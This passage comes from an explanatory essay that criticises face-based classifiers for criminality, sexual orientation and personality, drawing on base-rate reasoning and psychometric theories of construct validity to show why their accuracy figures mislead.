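| B to E | Deciding to commit a crime changes the face |
| C to E | Committing the crime changes the face |
| D and E | Arrest and conviction change the face |
| D only | Conviction changes the face, and release changes it back |

Labelling all five pictures "criminal" amounts to accepting Lombroso's theory of the born criminal. The other choices require the face to change visibly at a moment when nothing happens to it. Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who argues that a conviction alters someone's features.

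The labels would also vary with the law. A marijuana user's photograph would be labeled "criminal" under American federal law but not under the laws of many states. The label on a photograph of a man who raped his wife would have changed when his state made marital rape a crime, as American states did between the 1970s and the 1990s.

A classifier needs only a correlation, so photographs could carry some information about convictions even though no crime ever changed anyone's features. For example, poverty and hard living may age a face and also make a conviction more likely. The thought experiment does not exclude this. But the developer would then be predicting convictions from signs of hardship, when police and courts could learn about that hardship more directly, and would have to give up the claim that the program detects a criminal character.

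### Impressions, circular checks and repeated attempts

Developers can also get a high score on an invalid target by training a model on people's first impressions and then treating its output as a fact about the person in the picture. The psychologist Alexander Todorov has shown that people largely agree about which faces look trustworthy or dominant, and his laboratory has built models that predict these judgements. Such a model can be very accurate, because the impressions are real and researchers can record them. But people can agree about someone's character and still be wrong, and Todorov himself rejects the idea that faces reveal character.

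Wu and Zhang cited Todorov's work to support their project, and their reply said their only motive was to see whether machines could acquire human first impressions. Their labels do not fit this account, because teaching a model first impressions would have required people's ratings of each face, and they used police records. Wu did use such ratings in a later study, in which young Chinese men matched words like "sweet" and "pompous" to photographs of women. He told Undark magazine, in *Facing Facts*, that the study says "NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions". *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) makes the same distinction for GlanceFace, a system that infers personality from faces. It states that the system's outputs are perceived impressions and should not inform high-stakes decisions.

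Researchers can also go wrong by checking a result against a measure that shares its defects. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, describe a well-known example by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier to tell gay from straight people in photographs the subjects had posted online. They reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, and attributed the result to hormones in the womb, which they believed shape both sexual orientation and the face. To support this, they trained another network to tell women from men and used its output as a measure of femininity. Gay men's faces scored as more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces as more masculine than straight women's.

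Andrews and colleagues call this reasoning circular. They argue that because both measures used the same facial features, any boundary between gay and straight faces was bound to appear as a departure from the typical male or female face. This slightly overstates the problem, because the femininity scores could have come out equal or reversed, but the check was still not independent. Makeup and beards can affect both classifiers, and critics found that the groups differed in makeup, facial hair and glasses, and above all in the angle of the head and camera. The femininity scores therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of hormones from that of how people present themselves.

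When Kosinski and his co-authors controlled for grooming and expression in a 2024 study of political orientation, the correlation between predicted and actual orientation was only 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation. Even that correlation may not come from facial structure. Andrews and colleagues note that the network relied on the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and jaw, whose apparent proportions change most when someone tips their head forward.

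Some classifiers use circularly defined labels. Kabir and colleagues reported 89.5% accuracy at sorting faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal", but did not explain how they had assigned people to these groups. Andrews and colleagues think they probably typed the words into a search engine and kept the pictures it returned. If so, "autistic" meant whatever the search engine returned for that word, and the accuracy figure measured how often the classifier agreed with the search engine. All the sample pictures in the "autistic" class showed people with chromosomal disorders, although autism has no known facial signs.

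A developer can also get a high score by chance after enough attempts. Bowyer and colleagues warn about "data dredging", in which researchers keep changing the training procedure until the score on the test data is high. Testing many traits and reporting only the successes has the same effect. Suppose a developer tests a detector on ten people, half of whom have the trait. Random guesses will be right for at least nine of them about 1% of the time. If the developer tries a hundred unrelated traits, each with a new set of guesses, there is a 66% chance that at least one detector will score 90% or higher.

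Luck can produce a score of 90% only on a very small test. It would practically never do so with several hundred test photographs, so it cannot explain the results of Wu and Zhang, who also reported all thirteen combinations of classifier and features that they tried. But Andrews and colleagues describe a lie detector that its developers tested on only four people, and a product advertised to defence contractors as able to detect "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing". A buyer who sees only a list of successful detectors cannot tell how many others the developer tried and dropped.

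### Why more photographs would not settle the question

Andrews and colleagues argue that all data contain regularities, some from the world and some from the way people collected and labelled the data, and that accuracy alone does not show which kind a model has learned. They agree with defenders of these studies that the patterns are real, but dispute the defenders' frequent claim that a pattern must reflect something real in the world if it holds up on new photographs. More data of the same kind may even strengthen the false impression that it does. Liu and He found that their network got better at identifying the source of new pictures as they gave it more training examples.

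Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, express the problem as an identity. Let o stand for everything the developer records about a person, here the photograph and the label. Let z stand for a hidden property, such as a disposition to commit crimes. Then

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

The left-hand side is the probability of each combination of record and hidden property. On the right, p(o) is the probability of the record, and q(z | o) is the probability that someone with that record has the hidden property. Collecting more photographs improves the estimate of p(o) but gives no information about q, because z does not appear in any record. The developer has to assume a value for q, and every assumption fits the data equally well.

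Suppose half the people in a collection of photographs are labelled "criminal". The developer assumes that 90% of them have a criminal disposition and that 10% of the others do. A critic assumes that the figure is 20% in both groups, so the label is unrelated to disposition. The photographs and labels would be exactly the same in either case. Ten million more photographs would not settle the disagreement, and neither would a more accurate classifier, because it would only predict the labels better.

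The same difficulty arises with properties that certainly exist. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which officials know only the number of recorded cases. A thousand cases could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. Officials can find out which is true by testing a random sample of the population, which provides a different kind of evidence, but not by counting cases more carefully.

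Some hidden properties can therefore still be known, despite the identity. Mukundan and colleagues contrast doubtful targets with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that software can detect in photographs of the retina. Doctors have a clinical definition of the disease and know that it visibly damages the retina, and specialists can check the software by examining the same photographs. This knowledge justifies a particular choice of q. Developers who look for criminality in faces have no comparable knowledge and cannot get it from their classifier's accuracy.

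### What 90% means when the property is rare

Even a detector of a real property can mislead people who know only its accuracy. Suppose that 1% of people have the property and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This means that it flags 90% of the people who have the property and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the property, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 others. The proportion of flagged people who have the property is

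900 / (900 + 9,900) ≈ 8.3%

so about eleven out of every twelve people it flags do not have it. In a laboratory test with equal numbers in each class, 90% of the flags would have been correct. The detector is the same in both cases, but in the city there are 99 people without the property for each person with it. Accuracy hides this, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate there.

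Wu and Zhang made a similar calculation in their reply. Using a true positive rate of 89%, a false positive rate of 7% and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36%, they found that a man their classifier flags has only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. They meant this to calm critics who feared the classifier would be used, and said they opposed any practical use. Andrews and colleagues point out that the reply contrasts sharply with the original paper, which claimed strong evidence that the method was valid.

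Published estimates of the harm can be wrong because they ignore the base rate, the share of people who have the property. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates how many innocent people a system would flag if it scanned everyone in London, assuming a population of 9.6 million of whom 1% to 2% are criminals. With 95% recall (also called sensitivity) and 95% precision, the answer is 4,800 to 9,600. But precision is the share of flagged people who are criminals, and a low base rate lowers it. If 1% are criminals and the system instead has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it will flag about 475,000 innocent Londoners, roughly a hundred times Sublime's lower figure.

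These calculations all favour a face classifier, because they assume that its error rates stay the same outside the laboratory and that a flag is related to the property. Neither assumption holds for a classifier that has learned to recognise the source of a photograph. A street camera is a single source, so the differences between police and web photographs no longer separate anyone. If the classifier flagged 63% of passers-by, as Bowyer and colleagues' classifier did with the FERET portraits, it would flag 63,000 people in the city of 100,000. About 630 of them, or 1%, would have the property, the same share as in a random sample.

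## How does psychometrics test whether a construct is real?

A psychologist who writes an anxiety test cannot check its scores against the truth, because there is no record of how anxious people actually are. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, has several theories of what would justify reading the scores as anxiety. Reading a face classifier's scores as criminality fails under all of them, for different reasons. The theories disagree about whether the measured property has to exist, and this disagreement matters more for a less far-fetched target, such as "extremist".

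### A network of laws

In the early 1950s, psychologists usually validated a test in one of two ways. They could correlate its scores with an outcome they wanted to predict, such as when an employer compares applicants' scores on a block puzzle with their later job performance. Or they could show that its questions fairly sampled the relevant material, as in a spelling test. Neither method works for anxiety, which has no agreed outcome to predict and no agreed list of contents to sample. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described construct validation for such cases.

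Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating doesn't require any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then add more imaginary results. The scores have a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety disorder score highest on average, and psychopaths lowest. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Each result alone would prove little, but together they fit what psychologists believe about anxiety.

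For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. At least some of these laws must involve something observable. Anyone can then test the construct by deriving a prediction from the laws and checking it.

A crude measure can be enough to start with. People once judged heat only by touch, then noticed that mercury expands near things that feel hot. Thermometers turned out to be more consistent than touch, and samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually explained why, and thermometers replaced touch as the standard. To justify using convictions as a similar starting point for a face classifier, a developer would first need results like the melting points, for example that the classifier's scores predict unprosecuted offences better than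 convictions do.

Of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, the Pd scale (for "psychopathic deviate") is the closest to a measure of criminality. Psychologists derived this part of a personality questionnaire from hospital patients diagnosed with asocial psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. The hunters and the actors have no single outcome in common. Cronbach and Meehl count these results as evidence for the scale because clinicians who knew the questionnaire could predict them from a rough idea of the psychopathic personality. A sceptic may reply that such a rough idea would fit many other groups too, and Cronbach and Meehl concede that a construct's meaning is vague when the network of laws around it is sparse.

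Someone who claims that criminality shows in the face would have to write down such a network and test it. Goring in effect did this. He predicted that men with more convictions would have stronger physical signs, and he found no relation. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was unsuitable. Researchers may repair the theory, but they must test the new version on fresh data. Lombroso skipped this step when he added "hidden epilepsy" to his account of crime. When someone wants to use a test in practice, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof "on the test" and treat negative evidence as a reason not to use it.

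They also want researchers to estimate how valid a test is, rather than declare it valid. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a creative problem in the laboratory, about 36% is tentatively relevant, so the true share lies between 36% and 84%. A face score that correlates at 0.90 with the source of the photograph would leave at most 19% for anything else.

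A very close match between scores and groups can also count against a test. On a scale of attitudes to the church, churchgoers should score higher on average than other people, but the groups should overlap because some people attend without enthusiasm. Similarly, in the town described earlier, where the police arrested 60 of the 200 offenders and 20 innocent people, a perfect detector of offending would disagree with the arrest records about 160 of the 1,000 residents, so its measured accuracy would be only 84%. On a test set with equal numbers of arrested and other people, it would be about 80%. The exact ceiling depends on invented numbers, but label errors always keep it below 100%. Hashemi and Hall's 97% on photographs taken at arrest was therefore a reason for suspicion even before anyone looked at the image files.

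### Several traits, several methods

A network can look sound because all the measurements in it share a flaw. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. The two qualities are very unlikely to be that closely related. A good general impression of a teacher probably raised both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, concluded that every score reflects both a trait and a method, and that researchers who use only one method cannot separate them. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and a measure should not correlate too highly with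 measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants' conscientiousness and sociability from a photograph. A researcher collects the software's scores for 200 people, their answers to a personality questionnaire, and their colleagues' ratings of them. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure the agreement between two uses of the same method, such as scoring two photographs from one sitting.

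| | Photo: consc. | Photo: sociab. | Questionnaire: consc. | Questionnaire: sociab. | Colleagues: consc. | Colleagues: sociab. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: conscientiousness | (0.93) | | | | | |
| Photo: sociability | 0.72 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.06 | (0.85) | | | |
| Questionnaire: sociability | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 | (0.88) | | |
| Colleagues: conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
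| Colleagues: sociability | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske first check whether different methods agree on the same trait. The software's conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.08 with the questionnaire and 0.10 with colleagues' ratings. With 200 people, chance alone can easily produce correlations up to about 0.14. The correlations for sociability are slightly higher, at 0.12 and 0.18, but even at 0.18 the two measures share only about 3% of their variation.

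This agreement should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. The software fails this test too, because its conscientiousness score correlates more strongly with colleagues' ratings of sociability (0.20) than with their ratings of conscientiousness (0.10). The third criterion is that scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from one method. The software's scores for the two traits correlate at 0.72, far higher than either score correlates with any other method's score for the same trait. The software seems to be measuring mostly one thing, perhaps how much people smile, and reporting it as two traits. The fourth criterion is that the traits should be related in the same way whichever method the researcher uses, but this is informative only with at least three traits.

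A vendor could truthfully quote the reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.94, but they show only that the software gives similar photographs similar scores. In the rest of the table, the questionnaire scores and the colleagues' ratings agree reasonably well on each trait (0.45 and 0.50) and distinguish between the two traits (0.20 and 0.30). The traits therefore seem to be real, and the photographs are the wrong input.

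Real tables can look almost as bad. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 with each other, but at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same traits. The parts of a "social intelligence" test from the same decade correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other but tended to correlate more strongly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the researcher had no evidence of a separate ability.

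The best example that Campbell and Fiske found came from 124 trainee psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46, but the correlations for many of the other 21 traits were much lower. Few measures met the third criterion. Requiring all four criteria would have ruled out most of the personality psychology of 1959, so they work better for comparing measures than for accepting or rejecting them. Researchers still use the method, and Marsh and colleagues (2026) have extended it to latent correlations, which estimate how the traits are related after correcting for measurement error.

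When two methods disagree, either or both may be at fault, or the trait may not be a single thing. To test whether faces reveal criminality, a developer would need independent measures of offending, such as anonymous self-reports and accounts from people who know the subjects. The table would also need to include other properties that could explain the face scores, such as poverty and a tense expression. The face scores would have to agree with self-reported offending more closely than with tense expressions in the same photographs. Wang and Kosinski's check of sexual orientation against femininity could not have met this standard, because both scores came from the same faces. Even with a good result, a researcher can show only that a measure differs from the other traits in the table.

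### From the score to the decision

Psychologists originally treated construct validity as one of several types of validity. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that there is only one type, which covers both what a score means and what people do because of it. A test can fail by omitting part of the construct or by measuring something irrelevant. For example, a history exam with difficult wording partly measures reading skill, so poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick divides the evidence for validity into six aspects.

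| Aspect | What the evidence should show | A criminality classifier trained on mugshots and web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The material represents the construct | It uses one picture per person and no record of conduct |
| Substantive | The scores arise from the process that the theory describes | It may detect scanning traces or expressions |
| Structural | The scoring matches the structure of the construct | It gives embezzlers, burglars and deserters the same label |
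| Generalizability | The interpretation holds for other groups and settings | One such classifier flagged 63% of portraits of presumably innocent people |
| External | The scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Its developers compare it only with the labels of its own dataset |
| Consequential | Harm from using the scores does not come from a fault in the measurement | Police could stop people because of how someone photographed them |

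Including consequences in validity was controversial, but Messick does not call a test invalid just because its results are unwelcome. If an accurate mathematics test shows that a school teaches badly, any harm to its pupils' prospects is a problem for social policy, but if the pupils do badly because the questions are hard to read, the harm comes from the test. Messick had earlier arranged validity in a matrix that separated evidence from consequences and interpretation from use. Shepard (2016) calls that matrix a mistake because it divided things that belong together, and recommends validating a test for each use.

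Examining six aspects can produce a great deal of evidence with no clear stopping point. *Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) recounts Cronbach's 1980 complaint that a typical validation report had become a disordered heap of correlations without an argument. The educational researcher Michael Kane proposed that developers build the argument by listing every inference between the score and its intended use, then giving evidence for each. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, adopts this idea and calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming an interpretation and a use.

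Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. A researcher defines the intended inference, states the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against them, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. They borrow Kane's comparison with a bridge, which is unusable if one span fails, however strong the others are.

Suppose a police force wants to stop people whom a face classifier flags in the street. The first inference is that a high score on test photographs will hold for new photographs from the same collections, and the evidence for this is often good. The second is that the score will also hold for street cameras, which the experiment on portraits of presumably innocent people makes very doubtful. The third is that matching the labels amounts to detecting criminality, which is true only if the labels represent criminality. The last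 is that officers should stop the people the classifier flags. For decisions, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule reflects the drawbacks and benefits, is fair to subgroups and does not harm the wider system. More evidence for the first inference cannot make up for a failure at the third.

In Kane's approach, how much a developer must show depends on what they claim, so not every project has to prove that a construct exists. A developer who claims only that the program separates two collections of photographs can stop after the first inference.

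### Does the attribute have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) replaces these requirements with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. The definition does not include the strength of the evidence or the consequences of using the test.

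Criminality inferred from faces fails the first condition if, as argued earlier, the people whom different laws define as criminals share no single inner quality. Even if a general disposition to offend exists, criminality has trouble meeting the second condition, because that disposition would have to change the face or the photograph. A common cause would not be enough. If poverty both aged people's faces and led them to crime, for example, the disposition itself would still not be producing the scores.

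Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) argue in *The End of Construct Validity* that defining validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation of a measurement has absurd results. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and the evidence at the time supported interpreting certain measurements as amounts of it. Under this definition, the paper points out, that interpretation was valid until chemists refuted the theory, even though phlogiston never existed. The definition also allows the interpretation that a test measures nothing to have high construct validity. For example, there is good evidence that mugshot classifiers measure nothing about character, so this interpretation of their scores would have high construct validity.

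The objection succeeds against the definition, but a reviewer can use only the evidence available at the time. Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, distinguishes validity, which is whether an instrument measures the property, from validation, which is finding good reasons to think it does. When phlogiston theory was widely accepted, a careful reviewer might have approved an instrument for measuring phlogiston, even though it was never valid. The realist definition gives the reviewer a reason to reopen the case when the theory changes, but it could not have prevented the mistake.

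The causal condition also doesn't specify how strong the causal link must be. Larroulet Philippi argues that if all variation in the property must affect the score, and nothing else may, then even the best intelligence test fails, because it has a limited number of questions and the taker's mood also affects the result. If only some variation in the property must cause some variation in the score, far too many measures count as valid. Suppose that a real disposition to crime leads people to offend, that offending leads to arrests, and that arrests lead to mugshots with a recognisable scanning pattern. A program that detects the pattern would then count as a valid measure of the disposition. Larroulet Philippi concludes that how strong the link must be depends on the purpose of the measurement. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the score is for to apply even the realist definition.

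### Validity first, existence later

Zhao proposes to first check whether a test does what its developers want in a particular setting. For example, a company that surveys its customers can find out whether changes that raise satisfaction scores also raise profits, without a theory of what satisfaction is. Researchers may later propose constructs to explain why several useful tests work, but they should claim that a construct exists only if their theory becomes powerful enough to require it. On the realist view, by contrast, developers must show that a property exists and that the test measures it before they can call the test valid.

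This view rules out a common argument for dubious targets, although it sounds more permissive than the realist view. Supporters of the five-factor model of personality have argued that a fiction could not predict real-life outcomes, so the five factors must be real. Wu and Zhang reasoned similarly from their classifier's accuracy. Zhao rejects the inference from a useful test to a real property, because people choose and keep measurements for many practical reasons besides accuracy. For example, organisations reuse old survey questions because new ones are expensive, and after some years nobody remembers why the questions took that form.

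A drawback of Zhao's view is that "valid" comes to mean little more than "useful here", while people outside the field take the word to mean more. Shepard, whom Zhao quotes, replies that courts and policymakers have already learned to use it to mean that a test suits its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs, reasoning that tests should assess people for the job and not in the abstract. Switching to a narrower technical meaning, in which a test can be valid and still unfit for the job, could mislead people who rely on the word. The next section covers whether usefulness is enough when nobody knows what a score measures.

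The realist and evidence-based accounts may be closer than they appear. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, compares Borsboom's and Messick's concepts, and Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Hood in treating the two accounts as complementary. On this reading, the realist account describes what would make a claim of measurement true, and the evidence-based account describes how to find out whether it is true. This distinction is sensible for a claim such as "this score measures anxiety", but it does not settle what to do when a developer has good evidence that a score is useful and no evidence that the property exists.

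### Is construct validation too easy to pass?

The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron asked in 2016 whether construct validation is valid. Larroulet Philippi describes their paper as a coherentist defence, meaning that it justifies a measure by how well it fits everything else researchers know, without treating any single piece of evidence as the foundation. Zhao counts them among those who have pointed out the method's deficiencies. Both descriptions can be right, because the method's logic can be sound even if researchers apply it carelessly.

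Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Campbell and Fiske had already noticed that journals usually printed only a fragment of the correlation table, such as a single correlation between two methods, which made the tests look better than they were.

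A developer could collect impressive evidence in the same way for a face classifier meant to detect criminality. Its scores might be higher for men than for women, for the young than for the old, and for faces that strangers find untrustworthy. Each result fits the theory that the program detects criminality, since young men commit more crime. But a program that detected scowls might produce the same results if young men scowl more in photographs. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence when the rival explanation implies a different result. For example, the developer could predict that the scores will still separate offenders from others when everyone wears the same expression in front of the same camera.

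Cronbach and Meehl's own rules would exclude most such files, since they require an explicit theory, fresh data after every change to it, and a report of failures as well as successes. But when a prediction fails, the rules let researchers keep the test and blame the theory. The method therefore works as a safeguard only if someone holds the developer to predictions made in advance.

### Can "extremist" pass?

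A project to detect criminality from faces fails whether or not criminality exists, so a reviewer doesn't need to settle that question. Software that flags extremists for a security agency is harder to judge. Some people do plan political violence, so the word "extremism" refers to something, but governments decide where extremism begins, and they disagree. The agency may ask whether it must prove that extremism exists before it builds the software.

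On the realist view, a construct must exist and affect the data used to measure it, and a socially defined construct can meet that requirement. Marriage exists only because people and laws recognise it, yet being married causes entries in registers and tax records. Similarly, if a law defines an extremist as a member of a banned organisation, some people may fit that definition, and their membership can leave traces such as payments. A hidden readiness for violence in someone who has done nothing is much closer to a supposed trait like criminality, and an agency that wanted to predict it would have to show that it is a single property and that it affects the data.

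Zhao would not ask for this proof first, and gives an example of a construct that people partly made. In the nineteenth century, American campaigners argued that wives should own a share of the family's property because they had contributed labour to the household. Nobody could settle by measurement whether housework counted as labour, but the answer was not arbitrary. People reached it through years of public and legal argument, which also changed what they meant by labour. "Extremist" could acquire a defensible meaning in a similar way. A developer who settles the meaning by choosing training examples skips that argument and gives the people whom the software flags no part in the decision.

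Disagreement about a construct's meaning also makes a shared validation impossible. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. An "extremism score" has the same problem, because one agency may count only people who prepare attacks while another counts anyone who wants to abolish the constitution. Software that flags peaceful revolutionaries would work only for the second agency, so a vendor cannot validate the score for both. Each agency has to state its definition before anyone can test the score.

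Validation is easier if the agency stops trying to measure a hidden property. It could instead publish a definition of extremist posts, such as "posts that call for violence against a named group", and train software to find them. Validating the software would then be more like validating a spelling test. Reviewers would check whether the examples fairly sample the posts that the definition covers and whether independent readers agree on the labels. But if the agency treats a flagged post as evidence of what its author will do, it also needs a network of tested predictions about authors, and discriminant evidence that the score does not mainly track anger, piety or an interest in reporting on extremists.

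Usefulness is also a poor guide here, because measuring people can change the records that developers use to judge the measurement. Zhao cites the political scientist James Scott on German foresters who learned to calculate a forest's timber yield, then planted new forests to suit the calculation. Their figures became more accurate because they had changed the forests. Similarly, if an agency's software flags certain people and the agency watches them more closely than everyone else, it will find more offences among them, even if they offend no more often. The records will then match the scores better each year, and the agency may take this as proof that the software works.

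## If a score predicts outcomes, does it matter what it measures?

A security agency could answer doubts about its "extremism score" by no longer claiming that it measures extremism, and argue that if the scores forecast attacks, nobody needs to know what they measure. Anyone whose score forecasts something useful, such as pay, can make the same defence, and it has respectable precedents. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a psychologist could use a test to predict sweaty palms without interpreting the test. Employers prefer graduates of highly ranked schools without any theory of what a ranking measures. A defender can add that the usual alternative is an interviewer's hunch, which nobody has validated either.

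A good test of this defence is the "Photo Big 5", a personality score that economists computed from photographs. It is named after the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, that the score predicts the school rank, pay and careers of 96,000 graduates of American MBA programmes.

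### From a photograph to a personality score

The economists took their model from *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020). Kachur and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social network advertisements. After screening, they had 12,447 people who had answered a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves with a neutral expression. One neural network, trained to tell people apart, turned each face into a list of 128 numbers. A second network learned to predict the five questionnaire scores from that list, with separate versions for men and women.

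Kachur and colleagues tested their model on volunteers it had not seen. The correlation between predicted scores and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, with an average of 0.243. On average, the predictions therefore account for about 6% of the variation in questionnaire scores. The model correctly ranks two random people on a trait 58% of the time. Kachur and colleagues write that it "can hardly replace traditional personality measures". They also say they cannot separate the effect of facial features from that of makeup, camera angle and the other choices people make when they photograph themselves.

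Guenzel's team applied a later version of the model, trained on 128,453 people, to LinkedIn photographs (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025, fuller draft). They chose people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading American schools between 2000 and 2023 and whose first job afterwards was in the United States. The model produced scores for 70,593 men and 26,316 women. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, these graduates had not taken personality tests for the study, so nobody knows how accurate their scores are.

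For 273 graduates, the economists also had a school directory photograph, taken on average eight years before the LinkedIn one, and the two photographs gave fairly similar scores. The model therefore responds to something lasting in a person's face or style of photograph, but the similar scores do not show that the model is detecting personality.

The correlations between traits give reason to doubt that the photo scores measure only those traits. Photo scores for conscientiousness and openness correlate at 0.64 among the male graduates, but questionnaire scores for the same traits correlated at −0.12 among Kachur's male volunteers. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the photo scores correlate at −0.30 and the questionnaire scores at 0.41. American MBA graduates differ from Russian volunteers, but probably not enough to reverse both correlations. More likely, the photo scores mix the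 traits with something else in the pictures.

This problem also affects predictions made from data other than photographs. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality, mostly from digital records such as social media posts. The highest credible correlations between predicted traits and people's own questionnaire answers were 0.42 to 0.48, whereas two Big Five questionnaires measuring the same trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. The paper concludes that researchers cannot assume predicted traits will be linked to life outcomes in the way questionnaire scores are.

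### What the scores predict

For each outcome, Guenzel and colleagues compare the fifth of graduates whose scores are most "desirable" with the fifth whose scores are least desirable. "Desirable" means whatever mix of the five scores predicts the better outcome, so high extraversion counts against a graduate when the outcome is school rank and in their favour when it is pay. After controls for race, age, attractiveness, graduation year and features of the photograph such as blur, glasses and smiling, men in the top fifth had attended schools ranked 2.6 places higher than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the difference was 6.6 places.

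| Difference between the top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay after the MBA, controlling only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, also controlling for race, attractiveness, age, photograph and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| First pay, with the same controls and within the same job category | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Growth in pay over five years, with controls | 2.2% | 2.4% |
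| Time spent at the first employer, with controls | 20% | 37% |

For comparison, after controlling for school and other factors, Black men in the sample earned 3.5% less than White men, and Black women earned 7.3% less than White women. In a smaller sample from several top schools, the economists also controlled for grades and admission test scores, and the link between photo scores and pay hardly changed.

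The comparison with attractiveness overstates the Photo Big 5's advantage because it uses two different scales. Guenzel and colleagues set the 4.3% gap between the top and bottom fifths of men against a 1.4% gain from attractiveness, but the second figure is for a difference of one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the matching gap for attractiveness is about 3.9%, almost as large as for the whole Photo Big 5.

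The scores are also very weak predictors for any one person. Alone, they account for 0.1% of the variation in men's school rank and 1.2% of the variation in women's. Someone who used them to guess which of two random men had attended the higher-ranked school would be right about 51% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues reply that school rank and test scores also explain little of the variation in careers, and employers use them anyway. This is a fair point for a firm that sorts thousands of applicants, because a tiny advantage can add up, but it doesn't help an applicant rejected on such a weak signal.

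Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the LinkedIn data, estimates each graduate's pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who match on all of these get the same figure even if one earns twice as much. The pay results therefore reflect which jobs employers chose to give graduates.

Guenzel and colleagues warn against using their method in hiring. They call this statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form" because it judges people by features they can hardly change. They point out that a firm could adjust the scores so that every race and sex did equally well, but it would still reject some white men because of their faces. People would also have less reason to work on their personalities if the improvement did not show in a photograph. The warning has become firmer since the 2025 abstract, in which they called the scores suitable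 for wide adoption in research and hiring before raising ethical concerns. In the 2026 abstract, they mention screening by employers only as a concern.

### Personality or other people's reactions?

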